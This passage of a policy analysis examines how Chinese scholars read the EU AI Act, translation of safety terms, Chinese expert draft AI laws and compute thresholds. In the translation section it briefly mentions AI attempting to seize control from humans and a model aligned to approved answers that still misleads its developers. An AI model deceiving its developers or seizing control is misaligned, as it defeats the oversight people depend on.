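Much of the Chinese criticism of the Act originates in Europe. Xu and Zhang cite a remark by an EU official when they warn against "dystopian" thinking. Zhang and Ji cite the German industry federation and a Brussels think tank's estimate that regulating technology companies in advance cost the EU €85 billion in GDP. Su and Shen report a forecast that the Act would cut European AI investment by almost 20 per cent, though they add that other economists dispute it. Chinese scholars thus use European lobbying against the Act as a reason not to copy it.

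### Whether the EU's law will spread

Su and Shen, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ask a different question about the same law. The "Brussels effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules become global ones. Companies adopt them everywhere because they can't afford to lose the European market, and then press other governments to adopt them too. Su and Shen work through her five conditions:

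- The regulator has a large market.
- It has the capacity to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that can't move away, such as consumers (capital can).
- Companies find it too difficult or expensive to make a separate product for that market.

They think the EU meets the first three conditions and largely meets the fourth, but is weakest on the fifth. Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, which favours the EU, but digital companies are good at dividing their services by region. If a cheap "EU edition" becomes possible, the effect may not extend beyond the EU. They also doubt that EU legislators can follow the technology well enough to regulate it, because the region is behind in AI.

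Su and Shen then use Bradford's theory to advise China to choose regulatory targets that can't move, write standards that companies can't split by market, and aim for a Brussels effect of its own. They recommend a fairly light basic AI law, with stricter special rules for widely used systems.

Su and Shen's recommendation is close to Xu and Zhang's, a general law with special rules attached, but the two pairs start from opposite premises. Su and Shen want China to build on the size of its market and its lead in AI development. Xu and Zhang say that China's internal market is too small to support EU-style strictness and that China is still catching up with the United States. Since both descriptions of China lead to similar recommendations, the comparison with Europe probably has little influence on them. The compromise was already popular among Chinese scholars, and Xu and Zhang credit their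 version to one of them, Shen Weixing.

Authors have also read different versions of the AI Act. Su and Shen's article came out after the European Parliament had passed the final text, but it quotes the definition of AI from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which legislators had since replaced. It also says the EU covered general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT took off, although its own footnotes cite a Council draft from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. Its summary of the 2023 US executive order omits the compute threshold. All three 2024 articles still cite the same 2022 paper on the Commission's proposal, by Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui.

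### Parents, watchmen and partners

In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternal control, night-watchman care and companion-style regulation"), Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) of Peking University sort governments into three types instead of treating Europe as the teacher and China as the learner. In their scheme, the EU is a protective parent that sets strict rules before anything goes wrong. The United States is a night watchman that relies on existing law and steps in afterwards. China and Britain are "companions" that support their AI companies and monitor them closely.

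The metaphor comes from companionate marriage and companion animals. Ling and Ma acknowledge that it doesn't imply equality, because a regulator always has power over a company. They argue for pairing Britain and China because both have unitary governments, prefer rules for particular sectors to a single AI law, and rely on existing agencies with one in the lead. They give the lead role in Britain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and in China to the CAC.

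The comparison is weakest here, because the British office is independent of ministers and deals with personal data, while the CAC answers to the Party and polices what people may say online. Ling and Ma acknowledge large political differences between the two countries, but their four headings (legal tools, regulators, courts and local experiments) leave little room to discuss censorship. They say they are not ranking the models, but they also write that countries with ambitions in AI lean towards the companion type, which most readers in Beijing will recognise as praise.

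Ling had presented an early version at a workshop that Peking University ran with two Wharton School centres, and the authors thank Karman Lucero of Yale's China centre for advice on the American model. Despite this contact, they give the maximum EU fine as €30–40 million or 6–7 per cent of turnover, a range that covers successive drafts, when the final figure is €35 million or 7 per cent. They call the Act "horizontal", the EU's own term for a law that applies across sectors, whereas Xu and Zhang call it "vertical".

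By late 2025 Shen Wei was writing less about what China could learn. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* ("The two-way interaction of international and domestic AI law"), Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli (2025) compare the strengths and weaknesses of the EU, the United States and China in a table. They describe the EU as systematic but slow, the United States as permissive but neglectful of risk, and China as quick to respond but lacking a coherent system. As an example of China's speed, they cite its generative AI measures, which went from public draft to final text in about three months. They want China to use this speed to gain influence by getting rules that work at home adopted internationally.

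### Words that change on the way

The word anquan causes trouble even when the Chinese authorities provide the English themselves. The standards committee TC260 published its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework in both languages, and the foreign ministry did the same with China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative:

| Source | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework, on principles | 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观 | "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" |
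| TC260 framework, same passage | 人工智能安全风险 | "AI safety risks" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |

In the same passage, anquan is translated as "security" where the drafters echo Xi's security doctrine and as "safety" where they discuss AI. English readers therefore see two ideas where Chinese readers see one idea applied to a new subject. The third example is close to Xi's 2018 phrase, which English translators usually translate as "safe, reliable and controllable".

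The Chinese word 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security". When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, both names would normally have been translated as 人工智能安全研究所, which would have hidden the change. CAICT therefore left the new name in English. It explained the change as a move from broad concerns to practical applications, whereas the British government had said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For its own safety commitments, which companies sign, CAICT uses a web address that contains both "security" and "safety".

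"Loss of control" is usually translated into Chinese as 失控 (shikong), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. CAICT's 2024 report uses it for a system malfunction, listed with wrong decisions as an operational risk, and a few pages later for the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration's English text is worded more carefully, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". CAICT shortens this to "accidental loss of control", omitting alignment. Su and Shen summarise the same declaration in five points, none of which mentions frontier AI or catastrophe. Depending on which summary they read, a Chinese official could think the declaration was about machines going out of control or about ordinary good practice.

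The meaning of TC260's framework also shifts between languages, this time from Chinese to English, so foreign readers who quote the English version are quoting a more alarming claim. The Chinese version says that AI competing with humans for control "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), while the English version says "there is a risk" of AI "attempting to seize control from humans".

"Alignment" is translated as 对齐 (duiqi), the word for lining up text on a page or soldiers in a row. Brian Christian's Chinese publisher translated it as "human–machine alignment", which specifies what is being aligned. CAICT's 2026 report has a section on "safety alignment", by which it mainly means training a model on vetted data and rewarding it for safe answers. In China, safe answers include politically acceptable ones, so a model could be well aligned in this sense and still mislead its developers. CAICT also knows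 the sense of alignment that covers such behavior, since it lists failures of "value alignment" next to loss of control and recommends tests for deception.

"Regulatory sandbox" (监管沙盒) is a literal translation, and the rule behind it has caused more confusion than the term. British financial regulators invented the sandbox so that companies could try out new products under supervision, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have one for AI. Xu and Zhang describe it as a "safe harbour" in which an exemption from administrative penalties frees a company from responsibility for damage its system causes. Under the Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. Su and Shen had stated the liability rule correctly in the same journal a few months earlier. Xu and Zhang want China to run sandbox trials, and a Chinese scheme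 modelled on their account would be considerably more lenient towards companies than the European one.

### Chinese texts in English

A handful of organisations also translate Chinese texts for foreign readers. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, published the Academy of Social Sciences' draft AI law in English in 2023. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did the same for the scholars' draft in 2024. Concordia AI translates and summarises Chinese documents for its newsletter. Most foreign analysts don't read Chinese, so their picture of Chinese AI policy depends heavily on what these groups choose to translate.

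Translators working into English choose laws, drafts, standards and statements about severe risk, and seldom articles like Xu and Zhang's. Foreign readers therefore see a draft law with familiar features but miss the literature in which Chinese scholars debate those features and often reject the European version of them. A draft can also look more official in English than it is. CSET's translation is titled "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China", and only the words in brackets after the title show that scholars wrote it as a suggestion.

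Chinese institutions also choose their English wording with foreigners in mind. CnAISDA's English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development. Its Chinese name, which CAICT uses, reverses the order and translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.

Translators' choice of terms can suggest borrowing. Chinese regulators have a stock phrase, 分类分级, for sorting things into categories and grades. Translated as "risk-based tiers", it sounds like the EU's AI Act. Xu and Zhang think the EU grades risk more systematically than China does, but they date the Chinese practice to 2017, four years before the European Commission proposed the Act.

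## What do the expert drafts of an AI law take from abroad?

Chinese legal scholars started publishing draft AI laws in 2023, after the State Council announced that it would prepare an official one. Much in these drafts resembles the EU's AI Act, including risk grading, separate duties for developers and providers, regulatory sandboxes and human oversight. But many of the articles repeat China's own data and cybersecurity laws almost word for word, so a provision that looks newly imported may have been in Chinese law for years. Some of those earlier laws had already borrowed from Europe.

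### Three groups of drafters

Zhou Hui of the Academy of Social Sciences' law institute led the first group. It published its Model Law in August 2023, a second version in April 2024 and a third in March 2025.

Zhang Linghan led the second group, whose scholars' draft appeared in March 2024. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles. Six of the seven drafters were academics, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, was a senior engineer at CAICT.

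The third group, at Nanjing University, published a "Basic Law" in April 2026. According to AI Safety in China, it is 13 pages long, while the other two drafts are about 30 pages each, because it sets out principles and leaves the detail to later regulations. The draft is the first of four parallel laws that its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for a year earlier. The other three would cover risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI.

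| | EU AI Act | Academy of Social Sciences, 2023 | Scholars' draft, 2024 | Nanjing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Four levels of risk | Permit for AI on a negative list, filing for the rest | Extra duties for critical AI, grading by ministries for the rest | Prohibited uses and high-risk activities |
| List of banned uses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Main roles | Providers and deployers | Developers, providers and users | Developers, providers and users | Developers, providers, deployers and users |

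### What came from the AI Act

The clearest traces of the AI Act are in the first Academy draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Concordia AI translated for DigiChina. The draft defines AI as an automated system that works with some autonomy towards particular goals and influences a physical or virtual environment through predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Parliament had adopted a very similar definition two months earlier, adapting one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The 2024 drafters returned to an older idea of AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour.

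The Academy draft also calls for safety tests before a company puts AI "into use" or "on the market", phrases used in European product law. Companies whose AI is on the negative list would have to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and make sure people can take over at any time. The AI Act has similar requirements for companies that provide high-risk systems.

*Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou 2023) collects comments on this draft from five specialists. One, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart, noted that the AI Act, like the draft, divides duties between roles. The match is fairly loose, because the Act counts a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name as a provider, while the Chinese draft puts developers in a separate class. They have lighter duties than providers but must help the providers further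 down the chain. Another contributor, Qiheng Chen, considered this clearer than China's generative AI measures, which treat both developers and providers as service providers.

The first two groups left out the EU's list of banned practices, which includes some kinds of social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The 2024 drafters would allow social credit scoring if it improves risk management and doesn't cut people off from public services, and biometric recognition if it has a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose. Presumably they saw little point in proposing to ban things that the Chinese state does.

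The Nanjing scholars did write a list of bans, which covers harm to national security, terrorism, serious violations of dignity, large-scale unlawful discrimination, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The last ban doesn't apply to surveillance that Chinese law permits. Their high-risk list overlaps with the EU's on critical infrastructure, courts, education and employment. It also includes systems capable of "social mobilization", a phrase from the CAC's rules for online services that could sway public opinion or bring people onto the streets.

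The Academy draft uses the foreign term "sandbox" in the heading of one article, but the article itself calls it a "regulatory testing mechanism" and leaves all the rules to the regulator. The 2024 draft calls its version a pilot, a familiar word in Chinese economic policy. Both drafts would relieve companies of some liability but, unlike the AI Act, leave unclear whether an injured person could still claim compensation.

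### Borrowings from elsewhere

The 2024 drafters drew on foreign law for their copyright rule, which would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the new use differs in purpose or function from the original and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The first condition resembles what American judges call "transformative" use, and the second resembles a test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The Academy's third version is closer to EU copyright law because it lets developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the creators opt out.

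That version also protects whistleblowers, including people who report that a company has deliberately distorted the results of a safety assessment. Companies would need internal reporting procedures and could not retaliate. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) likened the clause to provisions in draft Californian legislation and suggested "potential mutual learning". The provisions are similar, but many countries protect whistleblowers, and the similarity is the only evidence of borrowing.

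Another article in the 2024 draft requires developers of 通用人工智能 to use "value alignment", carry out regular safety assessments and report the results. The Chinese term can mean either artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities, or general-purpose AI, the EU's category for models with many uses. The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can work in multiple fields, which doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. If it means general-purpose AI, the article would already apply to every large chatbot.

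The same drafters went further than the EU in exempting open-source AI. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many duties unless they are high-risk or banned. Zhang and colleagues exclude free and open-source AI from their entire draft law. Read literally, the draft would let a Chinese company avoid every duty, including those on large foundation models, by releasing its model as free and open source.

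Zhang Linghan later proposed conditions for exempting open-source developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) summarises a May 2025 essay in which she and He Jiaxin defended such exemptions, partly because open models help China become technologically independent. They would limit the exemptions to non-profit projects that release more than the model's trained parameters, publish risk assessments and fix vulnerabilities. Concordia doubted that some of this was technically possible, since a developer can't easily monitor or repair a model that others have already downloaded.

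### Critical AI and its Chinese model

The 2024 draft's "critical AI" category looks like a counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. It covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters and use. The second group would include many of the systems on the EU's high-risk list.

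The duties, however, follow China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, which protect systems such as power grids and telecoms networks. Under those regulations, an operator has to:

- plan, build and use security measures together with the system itself
- set up a dedicated security management unit
- assess the risks at least once a year
- give priority to secure and trustworthy suppliers
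- report a merger, division or dissolution to the authorities

The 2024 draft has all five, with "critical AI" in place of the infrastructure. The fifth makes obvious sense for a company that runs a power grid, but less for a start-up whose hiring software significantly affects someone's life.

Both the Academy and the 2024 drafters also propose to grade AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. These criteria come from China's Data Security Law of 2021, which uses them to grade data. The EU grades AI systems mainly by their purpose and whom they could hurt. Under the Chinese proposals, a harmless system could get a higher grade because it is important to the economy.

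The fines show how a European idea can arrive through an existing Chinese law. In serious cases, the 2024 draft would fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover, the same limits as in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. That law followed the EU's data protection regulation in tying fines to turnover. The Academy draft also sets a limit of 50 million yuan, but its turnover limit is 4 per cent, which matches the EU percentage.

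Drafters had practical reasons to reuse domestic wording. Legislators had already approved it, and companies had staff who knew how to comply with it. Dorwart expected companies to meet some of the new duties through their existing data protection work. He also expected problems where the two sets of rules overlap, such as when a company must file similar assessments with different authorities.

### The negative list

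Negotiators of trade and investment treaties used negative lists long before anyone applied them to AI. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, investors could enter any sector that a government had not listed as an exception. In 2013 China accepted this approach for its investment treaty talks with the United States, and the new free trade zone in Shanghai published a negative list for foreign investors that year. The talks never produced a treaty, but China kept using negative lists. Since 2018 it has also had a nationwide list, for both Chinese and foreign companies, of activities that are closed or need a permit, and all other activities are open.

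The Academy's drafters applied the idea to AI. A new national AI regulator would draw up the list and update it regularly. Anyone wanting to develop or offer AI on the list would first need a permit. The regulator would have ten working days to check the application for completeness and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten days. A company would have to apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risk.

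According to Webster and Zhou, the drafters presented the list as a way to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. The name probably helped too, because people in China associate negative lists with opening markets, so a permit system with that label sounds less like a new restriction.

AI that is not on the list would still face some regulation, whereas companies can go ahead with investments that are not on an investment list. AI providers would have to file their details and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launching a product. The deadline and most of the form come from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

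The Academy draft's system is also stricter than the AI Act in some ways. Its permit would be required before development began, whereas the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and generally does not apply to research before a product reaches the market. The Academy draft also requires a filing from every provider, while the Act imposes no requirements on most low-risk software.

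Applicants for a permit would have to be companies established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. An American laboratory would need a Chinese subsidiary run by a Chinese citizen before it could offer anything on the draft's list. China's investment list has similar conditions for some sectors, including jointly run schools. Trade negotiators designed this kind of list to open markets to foreigners, but the draft would use it to help keep them out.

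The drafters also used the term "negative list" for a different purpose. Another article lets the regulator list foreign organisations whose AI harms China's security or its citizens' rights, and then restrict or ban their work in China. This copies a blacklist in the 2021 law for foreign handlers of personal data. Johanna Costigan, one of the English-language commentators, understood the main list as a list of "off-limits" firms and services, which fits the blacklist better than the permit system.

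How much the negative list would restrict depends on what regulators put on it, and the draft gives no examples. The lawyer Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology it was supposed to protect. The Academy's group kept its licensing system for high-risk uses in the third version, but the other drafting groups did not adopt the negative list. The 2024 draft requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation already does.

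### The outside supervisors

Under the first Academy draft, every developer of a foundation model would have to set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. It would also have to publish a social responsibility report every year. A Western reader might connect this with the debate over how to oversee frontier AI companies. Its source is almost certainly Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which regulates large internet platforms:

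| Article 58 of the data law (2021) | Article 43 of the Academy draft (2023) |
|---|---|
| An independent body made up mainly of outsiders supervises the protection of personal information | An independent body made up mainly of outsiders supervises the development of the model |
| The platform writes open, fair and impartial rules for businesses that use it | The developer writes open, fair and impartial rules for businesses that use the model |
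| The platform stops serving businesses that seriously break the law on personal information | The developer takes measures such as stopping service to businesses that seriously break the AI law |
| The platform regularly publishes a social responsibility report and accepts public supervision | The developer publishes a social responsibility report every year and accepts public supervision |

In Chinese, the two articles share whole phrases, including 主要由外部成员组成的独立机构 ("an independent body composed mainly of external members"). Two teams drafting separately would be very unlikely to arrive at the same wording.

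Article 58's link to Europe is weaker. The first draft of China's data law, published in October 2020, had no special duties for platforms. That December, the European Commission proposed two laws for large platforms, one of which called the most powerful of them "gatekeepers". The second Chinese draft, from April 2021, added special duties for platforms, and Chinese lawyers often call the resulting article the gatekeeper clause. The timing and the nickname suggest that European debates helped persuade Chinese legislators to single out the largest platforms.

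The outside body did not come from Europe, however. The EU's platform laws rely on compliance officers inside the company, yearly audits by independent firms and enforcement by public authorities. Neither law requires a permanent supervisory body with a majority of outsiders. The Academy's article probably takes from Europe only the idea that a company on which many others depend should answer for some of what those others do. Chen saw this idea in the draft, writing that it recognised the "gate-keeper" role of companies that provide foundation models.

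The duty lost an important limit when the drafters moved it from platforms to models. Article 58 applies only to important platforms with very many users and complex businesses. The Academy's version applies to anyone who develops a foundation model, a term the draft doesn't define, so a university team with one modest model would need the same kind of supervisory body as Alibaba.

The outsiders would also have little power. The draft gives them no right to see particular documents, delay a release or report to the regulator, and the developer publishes the yearly report. The 2024 draft has no such body. Instead, companies with critical AI would set up their own security unit and name a person responsible, and the government would appoint an expert committee to advise it.

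### One AI office or several ministries

The Academy's drafters wanted a single National AI Office in charge of both developing and regulating AI. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act included an AI Office, which was a possible model, but the drafters wanted to solve a Chinese problem. Shi describes it with the saying "nine dragons governing water", meaning that many agencies claim authority over the same issues and get in each other's way. Their name for the office, 国家人工智能办公室, is also modelled on the CAC's, which in Chinese is the State Internet Information Office.

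Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. Scholars had asked for a single data protection agency, but the 2021 law let the CAC coordinate the work and left supervision divided between the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police. An AI office would need its own powers to investigate and punish, and the existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

Zhang and colleagues' draft avoids that fight by having each ministry regulate AI in its own field under a national coordination mechanism, so no ministry loses authority. It is easier to imagine the ministries accepting this, but it leaves regulation divided among them.

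### Does China need the law at all?

Some Chinese experts think this drafting is premature. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly.

Zhi Zhenfeng made the case for waiting more fully in his July interview with Legal Daily. He is one of the better-known advocates of this view, and works at the same Academy institute as Zhou Hui, the leader of the first drafting group. Zhi argues that AI in China is already covered by the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the ministries' targeted rules. While China waits, he expects court cases, local laws and trial legislation to show what works. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October article in Outlook, a magazine of the state news agency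 Xinhua, makes a similar argument for local laws, describing them as scouts for later rules.

Zhi told Legal Daily that the timing of a national law would depend on how well legislators understood how AI develops, how industries use it, and the existing rules and how regulators apply them. These conditions are sensible, but it's hard to see how anyone would know when China had met them. If AI keeps changing as fast as it has, legislators may never feel that they understand how it develops. Zhi wants some departmental rules, such as those on filing algorithms and assessing their safety, to move up to a higher legal rank in time, and he expects the next three to five years of law-making to settle who is liable for what. These two changes would cover a fair part of what the expert drafts contain.

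Dai Xin, interviewed alongside him, thought legislation should concentrate on a framework that identifies the values and interests the whole industry has to consider, and establishes who decides what and by which procedure. This approach is close to Nanjing's short Basic Law.

Although she led one of the drafts, Zhang Linghan also defends a slower route. In 2025 the State Council's legislative plan stopped mentioning a draft "AI Law" and promised only to advance legislation for AI's healthy development. Zhang disagreed with the many people who took this as a retreat, in a Legal Daily commentary that Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reproduces at length. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and the revision of the Company Law had passed despite being left out of some annual plans, and that other laws had passed under different titles from those in the plans.

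In her account, legislators can first add AI provisions to laws they are already revising, such as driver-assistance rules in the Road Traffic Safety Law. Ministries can issue small, targeted regulations, and comprehensive legislation can follow. But she thinks only a unified law can settle AI's legal status, its system of governance and who is liable for harm. She and Zhi disagree more about how much the smaller rules can achieve than about the order of legislation. As the author of a draft, she has an interest in showing that a unified law is still possible.

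Supporters of a law often argue that it would be good for business. Wang Jun, one of the Academy's drafters, said in 2023 that clear obligations could "significantly improve the business environment". Yu Fei, a vice-president of Zhang's university, similarly argued in Beijing News' *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibilities raise companies' costs. Li Shuguang, the law dean at Tianjin University, is more concerned about AI agents. In ScienceNet's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), he calls for a Basic Law soon, and for rules on how agents identify themselves, what they may do and what records they keep.

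The proposal that most closely copies the EU's risk levels came from members of the legislature. In 2025 Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies proposed a law that would sort AI into the same four levels as the EU's AI Act, in the same order: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems. But according to Geopolitechs, the National People's Congress is very unlikely to adopt anything resembling the AI Act as a whole.

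The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which gives Chinese opponents of a unified law an obvious argument. Zhi did not use this argument when discussing the timing of Chinese legislation. His conditions all concern what Chinese legislators know about the technology and Chinese practice. Zhang's commentary came out before the EU proposed the delay.

Expert drafts may go out of date if they have to wait. A government office asked the Academy scholar Zhou Hanhua and his team to work on personal data, and they produced a draft law in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. Webster and Zhou report that little of that draft is visible in the law China passed in 2021. An AI law could likewise keep little of the expert drafts. According to Legal 500, the legislature has published no official text, so nobody can yet check which of the drafts' provisions it would adopt.

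Scholars are still writing expert drafts of an AI law. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 listed "expert draft AI Laws", in the plural, among its headlines. Zhejiang University had launched its version three weeks earlier. According to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), it has 99 articles, cut from 174 over nearly half a year. The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia explained that the draft views risk as a mismatch between 能, 智 and 事, roughly capability, intelligence and the task at hand. This view owes little to the EU's risk levels. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

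## How did the compute threshold reach China, and what happened to it there?

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once the total number of calculations used to train it passes a set figure. These calculations are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The United States put a threshold in an executive order in October 2023, and the EU put a lower one in its AI Act. Two Chinese documents from 2024 use similar wording but don't give a number. They are a draft law by Zhang Linghan and other scholars, and the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

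### Why regulators count calculations

Training compute is a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Ideally, regulators would measure the danger directly, but no accepted test does that for a general-purpose model, and most existing tests work only on a finished model.

Training compute is also convenient to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate the total before training starts and that others can verify it afterwards. Developers already have to plan how many chips they need and for how long. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the British institute GovAI, makes much the same case. It proposes using compute as a first filter, so that crossing the threshold prompts a closer look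 at a model without implying that it is dangerous.

A fairly small group of people wrote this literature. Lennart Heim, one of Pistillo's co-authors, also worked on a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service. That study has the same main title as the GovAI paper.

A threshold also spares small developers, because a training run above it costs a lot of money. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, associated the American figure with runs of about $100 million and the European one with runs of about $10 million. Few companies had spent the larger sum on one run at the time, but many had spent the smaller one, probably including the French company Mistral. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which trains models of the size these rules are meant to catch.)

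### The foreign figures

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order required companies to tell the government about training runs above the threshold and share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

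Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

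The two American state laws are similar because New York amended its law to match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both states count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both also reserve the heaviest duties, such as publishing safety protocols, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would face lighter rules than Google.

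Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not enacted a comprehensive framework, but Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states would let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards.

### A worked example

For today's large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

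The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on any given token. DeepSeek's technical report gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to count:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

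That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

An outsider can check this total against the training time DeepSeek reported, about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run. Dividing the total by that time gives some 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at ordinary precision. That is a believable rate for a large training run. The calculation leaves out fine-tuning and failed experiments, but these would have to triple the total to bring V3 up to the EU's line.

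A model with fewer parameters can take much more compute to train. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, far fewer than V3. But all of them are active, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, more than eleven times V3's total.

The same problem arises with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* ("Model breakthroughs alone won't make a big AI industry"; Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3 is also a mixture of experts, so nobody can calculate its training compute from that total alone. Its 2025 predecessor, K2, had about 3.2 per cent of its parameters active at a time. If K3 has the same share, about 90 billion would be active, and training would cross the EU's threshold at around 19 trillion tokens, not many more than DeepSeek used for V3. This estimate is only illustrative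 and could be far off, but it suggests that the threshold is now within reach of Chinese laboratories.

### The case against thresholds

By the time TC260 published its framework in September 2024, Americans had been arguing about compute thresholds for months. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed and which was stricter than its successor, SB 53. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, collected the main complaints about the thresholds.

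Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the Californian bill, replied that it was the best measure available. They were partly talking about different things, because compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any particular harm. A small model trained on virus genomes might worry a biosecurity expert more than a large chatbot. The US order's lower threshold for biological models largely reflects this.

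The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. This would be a strong objection to a ban, but the US order required reports, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored both Californian bills, defended the figure as a way to exclude models already known to be incapable of causing critical harm.

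The objection that any fixed number goes out of date is harder to answer. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Clark had predicted in March 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

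As chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models rise above the threshold, and as training methods improve, a model can become dangerous while staying below it. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. Wiener and the Biden administration both treated their figures as temporary. The California legislature put a similar caution in the law itself, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary (findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

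Developers might also deliberately stay under a threshold. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned mentions both spreading training over many sites and combining several models in one system. A regulator can easily add up the compute of several models, but first has to decide which ones belong to the same system.

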